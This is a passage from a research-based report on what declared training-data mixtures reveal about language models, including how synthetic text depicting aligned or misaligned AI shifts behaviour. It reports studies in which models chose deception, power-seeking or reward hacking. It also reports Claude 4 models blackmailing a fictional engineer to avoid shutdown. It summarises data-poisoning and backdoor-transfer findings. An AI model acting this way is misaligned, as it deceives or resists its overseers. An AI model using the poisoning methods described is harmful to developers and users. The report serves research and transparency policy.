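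### Knowledge that appears above a threshold

Smooth formulas can fail badly for facts in a small category. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed short biographies of these people into ordinary web text, trained models on the mixture and tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

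A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, recalled almost none of the facts at 30% but about 80% of them at 40%.

Training for longer barely helped. At a weight of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the smaller model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times.

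Gu and colleagues, like Dai and Zheng, explain this as a competition for the model's limited capacity. If a fact is too rare, the model can reduce its overall loss more by using that capacity to learn web text. All the invented biographies were equally common, so they crossed the threshold together. In a real encyclopaedia some facts are much more common than others, so Gu and colleagues expect a less obvious jump for the category as a whole, though each fact can still have its own threshold.

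Larger models can learn rarer facts. In one set of experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model could learn a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The researchers found a similar trend in published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears online. The thresholds of 30% and 40% were high because the models were tiny and had many facts to learn, so those thresholds don't apply to a large commercial model.

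A category's weight alone is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. In a further experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues removed half the biographies and repeated the rest more often, keeping the category's total weight the same. Accuracy across the original set of biographies rose from near zero to 37%. If two developers declared the same weight for an encyclopaedia, the one that used fewer articles could therefore produce the model that recalls more facts.

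### What a reviewer can infer from the weights alone

A very low weight is usually the most informative. If code makes up 0.1% of the mixture, a reviewer can be fairly confident that the base model writes code poorly, because little of its training covered skills specific to code. This inference holds only if the developer didn't add code in a later training stage that the weights leave out.

The same reasoning applies to languages, although the experiments above varied kinds of text. A model will probably handle a language badly if that language has almost no weight, apart from whatever the model picks up from related languages. The reviewer needs the training weight rather than the share of stored text, because developers of multilingual models often boost rare languages. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a common method, which raises each language's share of the stored text to the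 power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 3.33, the value used for the multilingual models XLM-R and mT5, a language with 0.1% of the stored text beside one with 99.9% would receive about 11% of the training tokens.

Reviewers can sometimes detect heavy repetition too, if they know roughly how much text of that kind exists. Ai2 had 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks available for Olmo 3. A developer who gave the same amount of text a weight of 1% would start repeating it after 369 billion training tokens, and would exceed four passes after about 1.5 trillion. Chen, Murray and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no harm from up to four passes, so repetition alone doesn't show that the model is worse. Reviewers also have to know what "encyclopaedia" covers, since LLaMA's published figures imply about 26 billion tokens of Wikipedia, seven times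 Ai2's amount.

A large weight may only reflect what text was available, rather than what the developer valued. When Chen, Murray and colleagues set a strict limit on repetition, their method gave literature a larger weight, mainly because more useful text, such as pages about software development, had run out.

Most other inferences from category weights require the constants, the token total or the quality of the data. In the earlier example, 15% code gave a loss on code of 1.67. If another developer had cleaner code, so that the constant for training on code was −7.5 instead of −4.5, the same 15% would give a loss of 1.35, almost as low as the first developer would reach with 30%.

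### A worked declaration

Suppose a developer declares that the data for all of pre-training was 80% web pages, 15% code, 4% books and 1% encyclopaedia. It adds that the non-code text was 98% English and 0.001% Icelandic, but doesn't give the total number of tokens. The table grades what a reviewer could infer about the base model.

| Inference | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is much worse at Icelandic than at English | Strong | It read 98,000 times as much English |
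| It predicts code much better than the same model would with no code in training | Strong | Loss on code responds sharply to the weight of code |
| It read the encyclopaedia more than once | Strong if the stock is close to Ai2's, otherwise weak | Repetition would start at 369 billion tokens, less than even the smallest Olmicro model's training |
| It read the encyclopaedia more than four times | Weak | This needs about 1.5 trillion training tokens, even with a stock as small as Ai2's |
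| It is better at code than Olmo 3, with its 7% | Weak | Olmo 3 read 409 billion tokens of code, which this model would match only if it trained on more than 2.7 trillion tokens in total |
| It writes good long-form prose because of the books | Weak | Loss on books varied much less with the mixture, and web pages teach some of the same skills |
| It knows a particular obscure fact from the encyclopaedia | Unsupported | This depends on the model's size and how often the fact appears |
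| It is good at mathematics | Unsupported | Mathematics isn't a declared category, and the web pages could contain a lot or very little |
| It would score above 60% on MMLU | Unsupported | The weights don't determine a score without the model's size, the token total and results from comparable models |

The token total would be the most useful addition to this declaration. The reviewer could then calculate how many tokens of code the model was trained on and, given the size of the encyclopaedia, how many times training repeated it. A comparison with Olmo 3 would still be uncertain, because the reviewer wouldn't know how good either developer's code data was.

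## Why equal weights can give models that behave differently

Category weights are a better guide to a model's abilities than to its behaviour. Mixing laws use these weights to predict how well a model will handle code or books, assuming the text within each category stays the same. But the model's alignment prior depends partly on how that text portrays AI systems. Developers can add text about AI, remove it or reverse its message and still declare almost the same percentages.

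### Two models with the same category table

Tice and colleagues measured this effect by comparing four base models with 6.9 billion parameters each. All four trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, a public dataset, and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The researchers left the data unchanged for one model and filtered out most of the text about AI for another. For the remaining two, they kept everything and added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the tokens in both stages. These documents showed AI systems taking misaligned actions in one model's data and aligned actions in the other's.

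The researchers gave each model all 4,174 of their two-choice scenarios, on subjects such as deception, flattery, power-seeking and deliberate underperformance. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. They asked each question in eight formats, with the two answers in both orders, because small models are sensitive to wording.

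The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of these scenarios, taken from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each one, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in each direction, including research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

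| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The two models with added documents would have the same pre-training table, with about 99% web text and 1% synthetic text. Yet one chose the misaligned action 51% of the time on the article questions and 40% on the textbook questions, while the other chose it 9% and 6% of the time. A reviewer comparing the two declarations would have no reason to expect this difference.

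Most of the gap comes from the aligned examples. The misaligned ones raised the rate by six percentage points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. The researchers didn't have the budget to train several models per condition, so chance might explain some of those six points, but it is much less likely to explain a fall of 36 points.

Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have alerted the reviewer either. After post-training, the model trained with misaligned examples averaged 46% across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, and the model trained with aligned examples averaged 45%. Both scored 51% on MMLU. The European public summary wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't require developers to describe what their synthetic data depicts.

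To train the filtered model, the researchers replaced the 9.3% of pre-training data that the filter flagged with repeated text from the rest of the dataset. The filtered and unfiltered models therefore had the same category weights (100% web text) and the same number of training tokens, but the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time and the unfiltered model 45%.

Removing 9.3% of the data lowered the rate by 14 points, while adding about 1% lowered it by 36 points. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the aligned documents show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model was trained on very little text about AI systems in such situations. The filtered model also scored worse than the unfiltered one on questionnaires about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

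### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the synthetic documents only near the end. Some received 500 million tokens of them during mid-training. Others received the same amount in a short extra stage after mid-training, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary mid-training data. The documents made up less than 0.1% of each model's training tokens, so a table of weights rounded to whole percentages would not show them.

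All the models then went through the same post-training, based on Ai2's recipe for Olmo 3. The researchers trained them on 2.15 million example conversations and then on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. Without added documents, the rate was 45% before post-training and 35% after.

| Timing of the additions | Misaligned examples: base model | Misaligned examples: after post-training | Aligned examples: base model | Aligned examples: after post-training |
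|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout (5.5 billion tokens) | 51% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Mid-training only (0.5 billion) | 67% | 45% | 6% | 24% |
| After mid-training (0.5 billion) | 74% | 46% | 1% | 15% |

In the base models, a tenth of the documents had a larger effect when they came late in training. This is a serious problem for declarations that pool all stages of training. The model that received misaligned examples after mid-training would have almost the same pooled table as the unfiltered model, but it chose the misaligned action 74% of the time instead of 45%.

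The model that read misaligned examples throughout training had a misalignment rate of 27% after post-training, compared with 35% for the model with no added documents. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply copy the AI systems they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. This fits some earlier research, but it doesn't explain why the same model had already become much less misaligned early in mid-training, while it was still reading the same proportion of misaligned examples. The researchers could not explain that drop.

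Reviewers should therefore be careful when interpreting a declaration such as "1% synthetic text depicting misaligned AI". It would suggest that the base model behaves somewhat worse, but the finished assistant could behave better or worse depending on when the developer added the text.

### Does the effect carry over to larger models?

These experiments are limited by the models' small size, the two-choice format, and the close match between the training documents and most of the questions. Even the textbook questions had the same format and similar themes.

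In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents and another on 230,000 misaligned ones, with about 340 million tokens in each set. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. None had safety training, which might have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

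The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but they differed less from one another than the original models did. All three also chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had.

The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. OpenAI used several conversational tests, including one built from ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on all but two. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model could act, for example by cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

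On the conversation tests, models trained with either set of documents did at least as well as those trained without them. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well. If so, the amount of text about AI could be more informative than how that text portrays AI, at least for models like this one. OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might have worked better earlier in training.

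*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment by other researchers on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Training on documents stating that language models do this more often made the models do it more, and training on documents stating the opposite made them do it less.

### Pre-training against post-training

If post-training mostly determines how an assistant behaves, even a detailed declaration of the pre-training mixture would reveal little about that behavior. OpenAI's results support this view, since further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, had a larger effect on its conversation and action tests than the documents did.

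Tice and colleagues' results partly support it too. Post-training narrowed the gap between the two models with the same category table from 42 points to 14 on the article questions. Its safety examples mostly dealt with harmful requests from users, not with AI systems that deceive people or seek power, so more closely targeted examples might have narrowed the gap further.

A September 2026 experiment shows how little post-training data it can take to change a model's behavior. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small set of 8,192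 examples. In every example, the cheapest crew was also the one the charter favored.

In test cases where following the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second copy, trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and fine-tuned on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both behaviors, so the difference came from the documents.

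The researchers then replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The replacement examples for the charter model contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million in the documents. In conversation, the charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an interviewer would have missed the change.

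The documents were also weak at teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples, the model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without documents about the charter. The gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. Baines and colleagues caution that the task is simple, that they ran most conditions only once, and that leading developers may have better methods.

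The best evidence for the lasting influence of pre-training comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mainly blame gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the blackmail test the model worked on its own with software tools. They think the model relied in this unfamiliar setting on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI characters behave. The model also behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

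To change that starting point, they trained a base model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning trained the model to be harmless, so its goal was similar to that of the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was meant to improve reasoning, which may be why the results differ.

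Kutasov and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for post-training. They trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas but never faced one itself. Its average rate of misaligned actions across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell from 22% to about 1%.

Most of these results fit a fairly simple account in which post-training overrides the pre-training prior on the questions it addresses, so the prior matters most on the questions it leaves open. OpenAI's results fit less well. Its three models had no safety training, so the documents should have been able to influence behaviour, yet they made no consistent difference on realistic tests. The effect may depend on how closely a test resembles the documents. It may also be weaker in large models with extensive reasoning training.

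The declared mixture therefore matters more for judging a base model than a finished assistant, especially if other companies will fine-tune the base model. Judging an assistant also requires information about its post-training data. Reviewers can test the assistant directly, but the result won't show which stage produced the behaviour. On Tice and colleagues' article questions, without a system prompt (the general instructions that precede a conversation), the post-trained 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose the misaligned action 44% of the time, compared with 15% for that of Olmo 3. The two models differ in both pre-training and post-training.

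### Missing knowledge and planted documents

Filters can also remove dangerous knowledge, and that removal seems harder to reverse than a change in behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents containing terms associated with biological threats out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the researchers detected no loss in unrelated abilities.

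The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 100,000 tokens reversed a preference. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that a model has to learn a new subject from the beginning, but only has to switch between two ways of behaving if it has already learned both. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

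Tice and colleagues built their baseline from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, so the two teams applied different filters to the same web dataset. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the documents, mostly about biology, while Tice and colleagues removed 9.3% of the data, mostly about AI. A declaration of "100% web text, of which we filtered out about 9%" would fit both, even though the first model would lack knowledge of dangerous biology and the second would have a different alignment prior.

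Other changes are too small to show up in any table of percentages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents, planted in the training data to cause unwanted behaviour, affected models of several sizes. Olmo 3's mixture has 3.15 billion web documents, so 250 in a mixture that size would be about one in 12.6 million. A reviewer checking documents at random would almost certainly miss them.

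Poisoning usually aims to implant a particular behaviour, which may be easier than changing how a model behaves in general. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough to shift a model's alignment prior, whatever the model's size.

### What a useful declaration would include

A declaration would reveal something about the alignment prior only if it included a separate line for text about AI systems, a description of what any synthetic additions depict, and an account of what the filters removed. Those entries would look like this for the pre-training stage of Tice and colleagues' four models.

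| Entry | Unfiltered | Filtered | Misaligned examples | Aligned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Synthetic text about AI | None | None | 1% | 1% |
| What the synthetic text depicts | – | – | AI systems taking misaligned actions | AI systems taking aligned actions |
| What the filter for AI text removed | – | 9.3% of the data, mostly about AI | – | – |

The models barely differ in the first row, but the other three rows distinguish all of them. Developers should also report these entries for each stage of training, because 500 million tokens of synthetic text had a large effect when Tice and colleagues added them late in training.

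The amount of ordinary web text about AI is harder to state, so the table leaves it out. Tice and colleagues found this text with keyword lists that covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile machines in fiction. A developer with a shorter list would report a smaller share of the same data. The figure would be useful only if the developer also published its list or described its classifier.

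"Aligned" is also too broad a description of synthetic text. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories about well-behaved AI characters, one made up of classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion. Both worked much less well than the documents based on specific high-stakes scenarios. The researchers suspect that the stories contained too much plot and scenery, or that the scenario documents resembled the test more closely. A reviewer would learn more from a random sample of the synthetic documents than from a one-word label, and the developer could provide the sample without naming the sources of its web pages or books.

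## What is lost when sources are withheld, and the case for withholding them

Even if a developer described every category well and reported each stage of training separately, some questions would remain unanswered. A company choosing a model may want to know whether it was trained on the test questions used to calculate its advertised score, and a novelist may want to know whether it was trained on her books. The answers depend on which documents the developer used, where it got them and how it filtered them. Developers usually keep these details secret, partly for good reasons.

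### Were the test questions in the training data?

A test score is hard to interpret if the model has already trained on the test. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI reported strong results on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Others later found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

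Test questions can get into training data in several ways. People post test sets on public websites, where crawlers collect them. Test writers build questions from public text such as Wikipedia. Developers may also train a new model on questions that evaluators sent to an earlier one. Category weights can't reveal any of this, because a few thousand questions are a negligible share of the web pages.

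Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, all with results published before September 2024. They found adequate information about overlap between training and test data for only nine. Four of these had open training data. Developers of another four had published an overlap analysis, and Apple had described how it removed test data in advance.

Once a source is public, anyone can search it for test questions and answers. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4, the web dataset that supplied 15% of LLaMA's training mixture, and reported the results in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. C4 contained 15% of the reference summaries in XSum, a summarisation test, so a model trained on it could have memorised those answers. For QNLI, which asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question, C4 contained 54% of the sentences but only 2% of the questions. This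 is less worrying because the model would rarely have seen the sentence and the question together.

Developers usually measure overlap between training data and test questions by looking for identical runs of words or characters. This method misses translations and paraphrases, and it picks up stock phrases that appear in many test questions. A developer can publish overlap figures without naming its sources, so most of the arguments for secrecy don't apply to these figures. Zhang and colleagues ask developers to publish them for the public tests whose results they report. They also proposed a common method to make the figures comparable. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested in it, but it did not spread widely.

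### Did the developer obtain the text lawfully?

A line such as "4% books" could refer to out-of-copyright novels, books the developer licensed, or books it copied without permission. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs to know where the books came from and on what terms. Shen and colleagues note that questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

A list of sources helps but may not be enough. Blankvoort warns that many openly licensed datasets still contain copyrighted material, so a reviewer has to check where the text in a dataset came from as well as the dataset's licence. Knowing how the data was filtered can partly help. For example, Meta kept only GitHub projects under three permissive licences, from which a reviewer can learn something about the legal status of LLaMA's code.

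The law is also unsettled. Shen and colleagues point out that if training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, an exception in American copyright law, disclosure would not protect the people who wrote it. Separately, OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and a reviewer can't check whether a developer complied without knowing which model generated the synthetic text.

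### Which model wrote the synthetic text?

Which model generated the training text may also affect how the trained model behaves. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then take a "student" with the same base model as the teacher and fine-tune it on the remaining lists. The student often begins to name owls as its favourite animal and to mention them in answers to everyday questions.

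According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) can also pass from teacher to student in this way. But the paper cautions that the usual experiments can't distinguish a student that has learned to like owls from one that has only learned the concept its teacher favours.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

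Feng and colleagues think Nief and colleagues' conclusion about LoRA is wrong. They adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, separately for each size of LoRA add-on. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the student's weights. Training all the weights also transferred the preference when they used far more distinct examples, but repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. This matters for pre-training because it updates all the weights on an enormous amount of text.

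The student and teacher don't have to share a base model, although the effect is usually much stronger when they do. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small models. They counted a preference as transferred if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were copies of the same model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points, and in 14% of runs when they had different architectures, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

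A model that starts pre-training from random weights shares no base model with the one that wrote its synthetic text, so any transfer would probably be weak. The risk is greater if a developer turns a base model into an assistant, has the assistant write documents, and then trains the same base model on them. A reviewer needs the name of the generating model to tell these cases apart. All these experiments involved fine-tuning, so the size of the effect in a full pre-training run is unknown.

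### Whose language did the filters remove?

C4's creators removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist of "bad" words. This reduced the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by 7.6%, according to the counts in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025). Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to sort the documents by dialect and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

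The rule removed many pages it wasn't meant to. Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the removed pages and found that only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual documents. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

More recent filters have similar problems. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. They also found that African American Language made up about 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is restricted to educational pages. Both datasets come entirely from Common Crawl, so a developer could describe either as "100% web", even though their shares of African American Language differ by a factor of about 200.

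The classifier used in both studies makes many mistakes. Speakers of African American Language checked C4 documents that it had assigned to the dialect and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The exact percentages are uncertain as a result, although the gap between 42% and 6.2% is large.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines how filters treat mentions of different groups. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of those mentioning cisgender people. A reviewer who knows only that a developer "filtered for toxicity" therefore can't tell which groups lost text.

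Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filtered content they reviewed. This figure is too high to estimate the filters' general error rate, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. But it suggests that the filters remove a lot of text that people would consider acceptable.

If a developer publishes its filter rules, outsiders can study the effects of those rules without seeing its data. They can run the same rules on public web pages and compare what remains, much as Deas and colleagues did.

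### What each disclosure would answer

Shen and colleagues match each aim of transparency policy with the least disclosure that could achieve it. The table below similarly matches a reviewer's questions with levels of disclosure. Each column includes everything to its left, and a tick marks the first level that would normally answer the question if the developer is telling the truth.

| Reviewer's question | Weights only | Weights with category definitions | Filters added | Sources added | Full data |
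|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on almost no code? | ✓ | | | | |
| Does "web" include mathematical pages, or do they have their own line? | | ✓ | | | |
| Do the synthetic documents about AI show it behaving well or badly? | | ✓ | | | |
| Did the developer filter out text about biological weapons? | | | ✓ | | |
| Do the filters remove some dialects more than others? | | | ✓ | | |
| Did the developer try to remove test questions? | | | ✓ | | |
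| Which model wrote the synthetic text? | | | | ✓ | |
| Did the developer license its books? | | | | ✓ | |
| Did any test questions remain? | | | | | ✓ |
| Did the model train on a particular person's web page? | | | | | ✓ |
| How well does the text represent a particular community? | | | | | ✓ |

The boundary between the last two columns depends on the sources. If they are all public datasets, a reviewer can download them, apply the published filters and reconstruct something close to the full data. If the developer licensed its text privately or crawled the web itself, a list of names gives the reviewer nothing to search.

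### Developers' reasons for secrecy

One argument for withholding sources is that good data gives a developer an advantage that rivals could easily copy. In its case against California's disclosure law, xAI claimed that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets were all trade secrets, according to a press report reposted by SoylentNews. It argued that if OpenAI discovered an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. This argument is arguably even stronger for filters. A rival that learns about a licensed dataset still has to pay for it, but it can copy a filter for free and skip the experiments that went into designing it. A developer also can't make the information secret again after disclosing it.

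According to Jones Walker, the judge accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries under the law, which makes it harder to argue that summaries are ruinous. But a high-level summary reveals much less than exact filters or a complete list of sources, so their compliance doesn't show that publishing those details would be harmless.

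Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to hide filters and unusual sources from competitors, but a weaker reason to hide them from a reviewer who is bound by confidentiality and doesn't build models.

Disclosing sources can expose a developer to lawsuits, because it shows potential plaintiffs that their material was used. The law is unsettled, so a developer that believes its training was lawful could still spend years defending it, while a competitor that disclosed nothing avoids the expense.

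The risk of being sued explains why developers withhold their sources, but it doesn't justify doing so to the people whose work they used. Secrecy prevents those owners from enforcing their rights if the use was unlawful. If it was lawful, the developer has a fair complaint about legal costs, which lawmakers could address by clarifying the law or protecting developers that disclose in good faith. This risk applies mainly to sources. Disclosing most filters wouldn't expose a developer to a claim, although a rule for stripping out copyright notices might become evidence in one.

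Someone who wants to tamper with a model by planting harmful documents in its training data benefits from knowing which sites the developer uses and what its filters accept. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that an attacker wouldn't have to plant many. A planted page that scores well on a quality filter could also appear more than once in training, because developers such as Ai2 repeat the highest-scoring pages.

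This argument applies to filters as well as sources. It is strongest for small sites whose text a developer repeats often, and much weaker for Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub, which any attacker would already consider. Attackers can't use a list published after training to poison the finished model, but they could use it to poison the next one if the developer returns to the same sites and uses the same filters.

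A developer has duties to the people and companies that supply its data. A publisher that licenses its archive may insist that the developer keep the deal or its price confidential, and will rarely allow the developer to give the text away. A developer also can't simply publish its users' private conversations. Breaking these obligations could harm people who had no part in the decision to train a model.

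Confidentiality clauses cover less than developers might want to withhold. A clause about one archive doesn't usually prevent a developer from stating what share of its training tokens came from licensed text, or from describing filters it designed itself. When negotiating new contracts, developers can also ask for an exception for regulators and auditors, although existing contracts may be harder to change.

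### Options between secrecy and full release

Developers could answer many of these questions without publishing all their data. For example, they could define every category and publish sample documents from each, not only from the synthetic text. The main difficulties are checking the samples for personal information and getting permission to publish licensed text. Someone other than the developer should control the random selection, since the developer could otherwise choose its most presentable pages.

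Samples often miss rare material. Dodge and colleagues classified 0.07% of the documents in C4 as African American English. A random sample of 1,000 C4 documents would have about a 50% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reviewer would need nearly 4,300 documents, and many more to judge how well the documents classified this way represented the dialect.

Developers could also report the share of text that each filter removed. This would take little work, and it would reveal little to competitors because a percentage doesn't disclose the rule. It would alert reviewers to a filter that removed a lot, such as the one Tice and colleagues used for text about AI. Developers should also give the order of the filters, because a page that would fail two of them counts only against the one that ran earlier. A total can hide large differences between groups, as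 C4's 7.6% did, so the most useful figures would be broken down by topic, language and dialect, although the classifiers needed for those breakdowns make mistakes.

A search service could let people submit a document and learn whether the developer had included it in the training data. This would help authors, test designers and people concerned about privacy. Dodge and colleagues released a searchable index of C4, so such a service is technically feasible for hundreds of millions of documents, though Olmo 3's web data has nearly nine times as many as C4. The service's operator would have to decide what counts as a match when a page has been edited or quoted elsewhere.

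Shen and colleagues warn that this kind of access is costly and might reveal how a developer prepares its data. A rival could submit pages from many datasets to work out which ones the developer used, and an attacker could check whether planted pages had passed the filters. The developer could limit the number of searches or require people to show a connection to the document, but any confirmed match might still lead to a lawsuit. Users would also have to trust the developer when a search found no match, unless an auditor with access to the data tested the service.

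A reviewer with confidential access could answer nearly every question in the table. They could read the filter code, search the data for test questions, inspect licences and identify the models that wrote synthetic text, without giving any of this to competitors or attackers. The developer would have to pay for secure access and staff time, and the reviewer would need enough expertise to understand the files. The public would have to rely on the reviewer's account.

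Confidentiality doesn't fully remove the developer's fear of lawsuits, because the reviewer might find books the developer had no right to use. The two sides would have to agree in advance what the reviewer could disclose, and to whom. If the contract allowed the reviewer to publish only a verdict on the category weights, a novelist would still not learn whether the model had trained on her books, even if the reviewer had seen their titles in the files.

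## Estimating the mixture from the tokenizer

Reviewers without access to a developer's files can still examine the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Many developers publish their tokenizers, even for otherwise closed models, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their costs. A developer builds a tokenizer by running an algorithm over a large sample of text, and the result records which character sequences were common in that sample. If the sample had the same mixture as the pre-training data, a reviewer could use this record to check the declared weights.

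### How byte-pair encoding records frequencies

Most language models use tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm splits the text into words and the words into bytes, which are the first tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and then counts again. For example, if "th" and "e" are the most frequent pair, they become "the". This continues until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, which can be 200,000 tokens or more.

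The tokenizer keeps the list of merges in order and applies them to new text in the same order. Pairs near the top were the most common when the algorithm merged them. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in code and rare in prose. Two of the first 50 merges in an early Claude tokenizer build "self", which appears constantly in Python programs.

### From merges to proportions

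In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this order to estimate the mixture numerically. The reviewer collects sample text for each category, applies the tokenizer's merges one at a time, and counts how often each pair occurs in each category at every step. The pair that the tokenizer merged at each step must have been the most frequent in the developer's sample, which rules out any mixture in which another pair would have been more frequent.

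Suppose the sample contained only English and code, with English making up a share *a* and code 1 − *a*. The reviewer counts three pairs.

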